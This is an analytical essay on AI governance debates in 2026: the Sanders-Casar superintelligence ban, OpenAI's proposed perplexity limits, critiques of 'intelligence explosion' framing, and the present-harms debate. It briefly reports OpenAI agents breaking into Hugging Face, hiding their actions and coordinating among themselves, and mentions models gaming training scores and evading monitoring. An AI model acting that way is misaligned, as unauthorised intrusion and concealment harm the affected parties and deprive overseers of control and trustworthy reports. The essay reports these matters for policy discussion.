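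Senator Bernie Sanders argues that if AI companies' own leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build anything more advanced. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office described the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". This message may appeal to voters who distrust large companies, whatever they think about superintelligence. But the wording could put off legislators who share Sanders's fear of losing control of AI but not his politics.

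### The Sanders and Casar bill

A law that limits AI needs a measurable threshold, even if a campaign does not. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold for the pause as 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, which the department's secretary would adjust every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune systems above that threshold during the pause. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

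The definition of superintelligence is looser than the threshold for the pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so the ban would apply to AI well below what most specialists call superintelligence.

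The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. An incident Sanders cited when he announced the bill supports this objection, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they were doing. A supporter could answer that the law should cover such systems, but then it would ban some of today's products as well as dangerous future ones.

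Some people who take the risk seriously have also declined to support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, even one lasting years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposed a permanent ban adopted by the United States alone.

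By early December neither chamber had passed the bill. Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, and a day later Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, called on the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January. President Trump, who describes AI as a race the United States is winning, could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

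Casar has also proposed a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, which he called a priority for the next Congress in November, Reason reported. The full bill already lists recursive self-improvement among its precursor traits, according to the Hong Kong news report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (HK01). A separate ban would target only the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, so people who worry mainly about speed may prefer it. MIRI would probably consider it too weak, because people could still build a misaligned superintelligence by slower means.

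The narrower ban would also need a clear boundary. AI systems already do about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work with little supervision, so a law against AI helping to build AI would outlaw current practice. Amodei instead suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If training a leading system takes about three months, the wait would lengthen the time between generations to five or six months. That would slow an intelligence explosion, but it would not prevent one if each generation still brought large gains.

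### Agreed limits and the dispute over how to measure them

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human capabilities grew. To pass each one, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the first test would be whether it could reliably monitor what its models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

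Their metric comes from an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

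Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity, which measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as coding, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. This can greatly increase a model's abilities without changing the pretraining figure.

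Kaplan compared OpenAI's published figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the numbers:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
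| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it. He warned that they would use more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to get high scores in ways their developers did not intend. He would combine several checks, including tests of whether models can evade monitoring, figures on how much AI speeds up R&D, and auditors inside companies.

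Pachocki had conceded that perplexity misses later training and is hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any limit. This problem looks fixable, since an outside body could test every model on the same texts and count errors per character.

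Manipulation is harder to rule out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give every word containing that letter a probability of zero. An auditor would spot this trick easily but might miss a subtler one. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a slowdown, and that these methods could leak to rivals or produce a sudden leap once the limit was lifted. They still favour the proposal, because it would gain time and establish a standard that others could improve.

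Kaplan's evidence is a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but OpenAI hadn't proposed doing that. By early December, no company had agreed to a specific limit, and Pachocki hadn't named a first limit or a date for one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI also left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have.

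### Rivals, lost benefits and abuse of power

Altman and Brockman were much more doubtful about stopping when they wrote *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They argued that preventing superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, though they did think that tracking computing power and energy use could help inspectors a great deal. MIRI's off-switch also depends on such tracking, which is feasible because large data centres are hard to hide. Better algorithms make it harder by reducing the computing power needed for training. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and if the amount needed keeps falling, inspectors will have to watch ever smaller clusters of chips.

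Many Americans fear that China would overtake the United States if it slowed AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. When the leader slows down, followers have less to copy. Limits on American computing power would therefore shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This is a good argument for a temporary slowdown, but it does little to support a permanent ban in one country, because a rival that kept going would eventually catch up. The Sanders and Casar bill instructs the government to seek international agreements, and its ban could hardly achieve its purpose without them.

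Delay would also harm people. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reported that when Ansari called for a pause, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI-powered research might save his life. Casar responds to such objections by saying that his bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Work on specialised medical systems might well continue, but the ban would probably cover a general system that could do the work of medical researchers.

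Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it would make people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tentatively estimated that a strong international agreement with a slowdown would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to about 7%. He later lowered his estimate of the reduction. Some of MIRI's critics think a pause would barely reduce the risk, because the serious dangers come only after people have gradually handed most decisions to AI. Someone who agrees has little reason to accept years of lost medical progress.

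The proposed department could refuse to authorise a model, or order a company to disconnect one from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The president would appoint its secretary, so a president could use these powers to punish an unfriendly company or protect a favoured one. Sanders answers that a handful of companies already hold too much power, and Casar says that no other industry gets to set its own tolerance for risk. Those are reasons to have a regulator, but neither is a safeguard against this one misusing its powers. Congress could restrain the department by requiring it to publish its reasons, giving companies a quick appeal to the courts, and making its emergency powers expire unless legislators renewed them.

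## The case for describing AI progress as fast but not explosive

People who want to prepare for an intelligence explosion and people who want to prevent one both accept the word "explosion". Others expect AI to change science, work and government a great deal but think "explosion" is the wrong word for that change. Their reasons are quite different, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

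### Thorstad's doubts about growth

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), focuses on how fast and for how long intelligence would have to grow. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he denies that self-improving AI will then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

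Ordinary exponential growth is too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling arrives sooner than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Growth of this kind has tended not to last. In 1960, researchers projected the hyperbolic growth of world population forward and concluded that the population would become infinite by 2026.

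Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt, and AI progress since 2024 has affected them unequally.

He first argues that a claim as unusual as an intelligence explosion starts with a low probability, so its supporters need strong evidence that it will happen, not merely that it could. That principle still holds, but supporters now have more evidence, including Anthropic's report that AI does a quarter of the company's R&D work with little supervision. Their claim is also more modest now. Chan and colleagues argue that years of advances might happen in months, which doesn't require a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

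Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too. Nothing since 2024 has overturned this premise, and Chan and colleagues accept it. They reply that AI labour may grow faster than the difficulty does, and the estimates they cite tend to support them, though the data are limited. The premise therefore supports Thorstad's conclusion less firmly than it did.

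Another argument is that bottlenecks would limit how much AI research can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. But a tenfold speed-up in AI research would fit a year's progress into about five weeks, which would be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. The limit also rises as AI takes over more of the work, reaching a hundredfold at 99%. Progress since 2024 has increased the automated share, but it hasn't shown which tasks will take longest to automate.

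Thorstad's argument from physical limits is mainly about chips. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, new factories cost billions of dollars, and circuits overheat if they draw too much power. These limits apply as much now as they did in 2024, but they matter less to a software-driven explosion, which would run on existing chips. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow such an explosion.

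The last premise has held up least well. Thorstad observed that exponential growth in computing power had produced, at best, linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Chips held about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He asked his opponents for a performance measure that rises exponentially, and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one.

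One candidate measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that systems can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person would need. Clark reports that this rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026, a roughly 1,400-fold increase in four years. Thorstad could fairly object that a system that manages a 12-hour task isn't 1,400 times more intelligent than one that manages a 30-second task. But AI research is made up of tasks, so their length is probably a better guide to how much of it AI can automate than any general measure of intelligence.

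Thorstad also examines the positive arguments for an explosion. Bostrom's can be written as a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. Suppose optimisation power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance would fall as 1/*I*, making growth proportional to *I*² and therefore hyperbolic. He based this on Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, which he believed had required roughly constant effort. But Thorstad points out that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace only by adding enormous amounts of labour and money.

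The philosopher David Chalmers relied on a single comparison, between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person. Thorstad objects that one moment early in a field's history, while easy discoveries remain, cannot show that growth will last. The same objection applies to Clark's figures, which cover four years. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against predictions of a godlike machine 18 months after the first capable one, but much weaker against predictions of a year or two of progress at ten times the usual pace, which most current warnings are about.

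### Surroundings and adoption

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of machine reasoning, argued that intelligence develops in a particular body and culture, serves particular tasks, and cannot be increased without limit by improving the brain alone. A child with a remarkable brain who grew up without language or schooling would solve few of the problems that educated adults solve, because much of human ability is stored in books, tools and institutions. Chollet argued that its surroundings would soon limit a more intelligent machine too. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments, yet it needs ever more people and money to keep up a roughly steady pace.

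His later definition of intelligence, which Thorstad mentions as one way to measure it, is how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, after accounting for its prior knowledge and practice. On that definition, "a thousand times more intelligent" means little unless the tasks are specified.

But in AI research, the surroundings are mostly digital and respond quickly. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can change a system, test it and keep whatever works, whereas progress in biology may have to wait for slow and costly experiments. Chollet's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a machine suddenly excelling at everything than to a burst of progress in AI research alone. He isn't a sceptic about AI in general, and in 2025 he co-founded Ndea, which aims to build AGI.

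The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what happens after an invention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it may transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations largely set. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting them, so a large advance in AI's capabilities need not have an equally large effect in practice. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and their workers' jobs. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to connect it to patient records, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

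AI companies are a problem for the argument that adoption is slow, because they use the technology they build and can adopt it within months. Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion inside such a company, although most people might feel its effects late. Some outsiders would also adopt AI quickly, such as criminals who want better hacking tools and don't need an organization's approval to use them.

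Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their disagreement with people who expect an explosion. In November 2025 they and members of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published a list of shared views. They agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagree about how likely such AI is in the near future.

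### An explosion of many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers in a Google team, keep the word "explosion" but change what it refers to, rejecting the picture of one vast mind improving itself. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March, they argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Primates' intelligence grew with the size of their groups, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no single member could. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy those accounts helped to run.

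Evans and his colleagues see the same pattern inside reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, they found something like an internal debate, in which different points of view question and correct one another. This emerged when developers rewarded the models for correct answers, though nobody had trained them to debate. By deliberately prompting and amplifying the debates, the researchers showed that the debates helped make the models more accurate.

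They conclude that the next explosion will grow "like a city", from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and that building institutions deserves as much effort as building agents. Models are usually corrected by having people rate their answers, which resembles a parent correcting a child and won't scale to billions of agents. Courts work because "judge" and "attorney" are defined roles regardless of who fills them, and societies of agents would need similar roles and checks. For instance, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring system for discrimination.

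The OpenAI agents that improvised a message board and broke into Hugging Face are a good argument for such rules. Their developers had given them separate tasks, but the agents behaved as a group. Still, the evidence about debate inside models doesn't show how fast AI will improve, and a society of agents could improve quickly. The mechanism that Chan and colleagues describe already involves the equivalent of millions of AI researchers working at once. Evans and colleagues therefore have a stronger case against I. J. Good's single machine than against the 2026 warning. Their statement that the explosion "is already here" is also likely to confuse readers who take "explosion" to mean a sudden acceleration.

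### Ball's range of outcomes

The policy analyst Dean Ball takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but thinks something milder is more likely. He is generally sceptical of regulation and, according to 80,000 Hours, was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball (2026) imagines a company with 1,000 research staff, 800 of whom look for ways to get more from the same computing power. He starts from an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that such work makes AI about four times as efficient each year, and asks what large numbers of automated researchers might add.

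Ball's figures are easier to compare with the definition of an explosion when expressed as doublings. Fourfold growth is two doublings, eightfold is three, and 40-fold is a little over five.

| Effect of automated researchers on the yearly gain | Efficiency gain per year | Time to make one year's gain at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 12 months |
| A fifth larger | 4.8-fold | about 10½ months |
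| Twice as large | 8-fold | 8 months |
| Ten times as large | 40-fold | about 4½ months |

Ball thinks the 40-fold case is unlikely because human researchers have probably found many of the practical gains already. Even in that case, one year would bring less than three years' worth of efficiency gains, which would not be an explosion unless the pace kept rising. The larger uncertainty concerns the other 200 staff, who look for entirely new approaches. If AI helped them find one, these calculations would be a poor guide to the pace of progress.

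*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published a week later, describes his cautious scenario by how often companies release noticeably better models. They did so every six to nine months until they learned to build reasoning models, and every three to four months after that. Automated research might shorten the interval to one or two months. In his most dramatic scenario, superintelligence follows within a few months to two years. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that today's systems speed up research by less than 50%, which put the two sides closer on the present than their wording suggested. The member added that the group expects an explosion only around the time AI can do all of the research.

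### The 2009 panel and its advice to the public

AI researchers have tried before to calm the public about an intelligence explosion. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

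The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), stressed in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the biologists at the earlier meeting had faced urgent risks, whereas AI was making "relatively graceful" progress that even its own researchers found somewhat disappointing. The panellists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. One subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer problems. Another subgroup foresaw a serious nearer problem, malicious software that learns about its targets.

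The interim report contained little of the reasoning it wanted scientists to share. Some panellists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and work out how likely one was, which was odd given the advice to reassure people. The report later appeared with responses in a book, as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). One response held that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because people would join in as time passed, mostly for happy reasons.

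In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that about five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers no longer felt comfortable. Machines were beginning to see and hear after half a century of failure, companies were investing on a new scale, and the success of neural networks had surprised many specialists who had given up on them.

Selman was describing the field, not his co-chair, Horvitz. After Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had voiced their fears about AI, Horvitz won an AAAI prize and said of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen" (ITPro, *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*). In June 2026, Udinmwen (2026), in *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap*, reported Horvitz's concern about a "narrowing window to understand AI". Three months later, Horvitz signed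 the paper by Chan and colleagues, as did Sheila McIlraith, another member of the 2009 panel.

Signing the paper doesn't prove that either person completely changed their mind, because the paper describes an explosion as uncertain. But the advice on communication did change. The panel's subgroup wanted to reassure the public in 2009, while the 2026 paper calls for urgent action by policymakers.

### What communicators would say instead

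A communicator who took this view would describe what AI does now, how quickly that is changing and how uncertain the next step is. For a general audience, the message might be: "AI companies use AI for a growing share of their own research. Progress is already fast and may get faster, but nobody knows by how much. Someone outside the companies should be able to check what they tell us." This message doesn't assume a particular growth curve, so it would still be true if the explosion never came.

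Other audiences would need different information. A journalist covering a new model would ask which organisations can use it, how often it fails and what has to change before it affects patients or workers. Officials who buy AI systems would learn who is responsible when agents from several companies interact. For legislators, Ball proposes independent verification. He compares present arrangements to a country where Walmart must publish its accounts but no auditors exist. California and New York had passed laws requiring AI developers to describe their safety measures, but neither law provided a way to check in advance that companies followed those measures. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a campaign group and its critics were arguing online about whether the company had broken the Californian law, and no trusted body could settle the matter.

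Ball also warns against declaring that all is lost and against trying to explain away everything strange about AI. He wants policymakers to discuss science-fiction problems in the "comparatively dull idioms of technocratic policymaking". That language suits officials, who need to know which rule to write. It may serve voters less well, since a dull message gives them little reason to ask a candidate about the subject.

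Another argument is that if an explosion is improbable, each briefing devoted to it takes time from something likelier. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that AI would choose to improve itself, and warns that a fixation on minor routes to disaster could make people overlook the main ones. But the case for shifting attention depends on the probability estimate being right, and in 2009 most of a distinguished panel misjudged how soon their field would speed up. Communicators who call an explosion unlikely should therefore say what would change their minds, so that their audience can tell when the reassurance no longer holds. Thorstad did this when he asked for a measure that rises exponentially.

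### When steady progress is still too fast

People who favour warnings can accept much of this and still find little comfort in the absence of an explosion. Suppose the length of task AI can complete kept growing about sixfold a year, as in Clark's figures, without accelerating. On a graph with a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upwards mean equal multiples, that progress would be a straight line. Yet a bill drafted when systems could complete 12-hour tasks, and passed two years later, would take effect when they could complete tasks of about 11 working weeks.

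Frequent releases would cause similar trouble. If a safety rule takes 18 months to write and adopt, about five better models would arrive in that time at the current pace of one every three or four months. In Ball's cautious case, between nine and 18 would arrive. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* points out that the public and policymakers already struggle to keep up with new models, and warns that political institutions aren't built to adapt if breakthroughs start to arrive every few weeks or days.

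People may also fail to notice when the pace changes. Ball imagines a bystander who watches one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. The driver would notice an enormous difference, but the bystander just sees two very fast cars. Ball expects that commentators could live through a dramatic acceleration of AI and complain that the promised breakthrough never came. If he is right, people will have to decide how to respond without waiting for progress to look explosive.

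Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that organisations adopt AI slowly too, which gives regulators time. That reply is reasonable for hospitals, schools and courts, where a new system does little until the institution accepts it, but poor for research inside AI companies and for cyberattacks and fraud, which a few people can attempt the day a model comes out. A legislator who hears only that there will be no explosion may decide that all of this can wait until the next session.

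## The case for talking about present harms instead

Some critics of the "intelligence explosion" framing would tell the public that AI progress is fast but not explosive, which still keeps the focus on speed. Others want public communication to start from what AI already does to workers, children and people under surveillance. Most of their case would hold even if an intelligence explosion were likely.

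Critics of the framing make three objections, often in the same essay: talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, it serves the interests of the companies building AI, and it makes human decisions look like natural events. Each objection needs different evidence, and some hold up better than others.

### Displacement

O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes all three objections in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema. His examples of present harm include Amazon warehouses, where handheld devices set workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind. Hundreds of thousands of content moderators, most of them in poorer countries, watch child abuse and other violence so that AI can learn to filter it. Police use software to choose which neighbourhoods to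 patrol. None of these practices requires superintelligence. O'Sullivan complains that debates about AI and work jump straight to whether all jobs will vanish, which makes reforming a warehouse seem hardly worth the trouble.

Governments can be distracted too. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) granted that policymakers could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but argued that limited time, money and political capital force them to choose. The White House had just negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI companies, which covered only models more powerful overall than any then available and included little about the reliability of products already on sale. When Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing scheme to Congress that year, he said it was not meant for what existing models could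 do, and he dismissed questions about privacy and copyright.

O'Shaughnessy also expected superintelligence to turn AI into a national security issue, which would move decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups have no seat. Some of his technical doubts look weaker now. He thought rising costs and a shortage of good training data might soon slow progress, but they haven't stopped it. Later progress doesn't change the fact that the commitments left out existing products, so they remain a good example of displacement.

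O'Sullivan's evidence about governments is weaker. He points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination but placed its strictest duties on developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce devoted mainly to extreme risks. These examples don't show that warehouse workers would have received better protection if nobody had mentioned extinction, since their employers would have opposed stronger protections anyway.

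The objection returned in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She argued that, whether or not the executives meant what they said, talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid discussing harms for which they were already responsible.

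Her examples also count against a strong version of the objection. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and three years of such warnings did not prevent a mass movement against data centres. Some politicians pursue both causes. In November 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence in the same statement, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. An essay titled *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people who worry about one danger from AI generally don't worry less about the others.

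The philosopher Huw Price (2024) objects to the demand to choose between present and future risks. In *Big bang, low bar*, he responds to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He thinks regulators need to deal with both kinds of risk, and that decisions about today's systems may limit what anyone can do about later ones. This is a good reason for governments to have staff who study an intelligence explosion, but a weaker reason to make one the centre of messages to voters, who have far less time for the subject and may have a more pressing problem with AI at work.

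### What the survey experiments found

If talk of existential risk displaces people's concern about AI's immediate harms, a survey can detect it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

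In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

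The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the displacement argument were right about individuals, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms, after headlines about existential risk | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
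| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant after correction | No clear change (up 0.07) |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, just short of significance after correction | No clear change (up 0.11) |

The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, since a study that tests dozens will find some apparent effects by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the displacement argument, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The clearest effect on immediate harms was in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as *more* capable of causing everyday damage. In every group of the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential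 ones.

Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. Their title claims somewhat more. The participants saw the headlines once, whereas the critics have years of coverage in mind. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, because they didn't have to rate one lower to rate another higher. Newspaper front pages and legislative sessions have limited room, and the experiments did not test what editors or legislators leave out. The headlines also weren't about AI research speeding itself up, so a message about an intelligence explosion might have a different effect. Hoes put the finding more carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present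 ones.

Campaigners therefore have little reason to fear that mentioning an intelligence explosion will make an audience indifferent to surveillance. They are more justified in examining what a bill or hearing leaves out, as O'Shaughnessy did.

### Interest

O'Sullivan asks who gains when people believe the story. He argues that if AI might destroy humanity, the companies that understand it best become indispensable guardians, a role he thinks conveniently requires enormous investment, light regulation and decisions made by a few people. He cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the companies drop their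 concern for humanity when it conflicts with profit. The episode shows that investors and staff could overpower the board, but staff might have backed Altman because they trusted him more than the board to handle the danger.

Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that the insiders who warn of extinction are sincere. He borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, who coined it for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. In Seymour's account, conscientious people use the danger to justify their work, concluding that they must build the technology before worse people do. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, replied from the same political side that companies exaggerate but the dangers are real.

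September 14, 2026, was the first trading day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. It provided a rough test of whether such warnings work as advertising, since share prices should have risen if they do. An index of chip makers fell 5.9%, though Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each gained 2% or more, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*. Investors apparently expected companies that buy chips to stay profitable if they bought fewer. SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, lost 11%, and Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares that year. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were a massive failure. One day's prices can't test O'Sullivan's claim that years of grand predictions helped the companies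 raise money.

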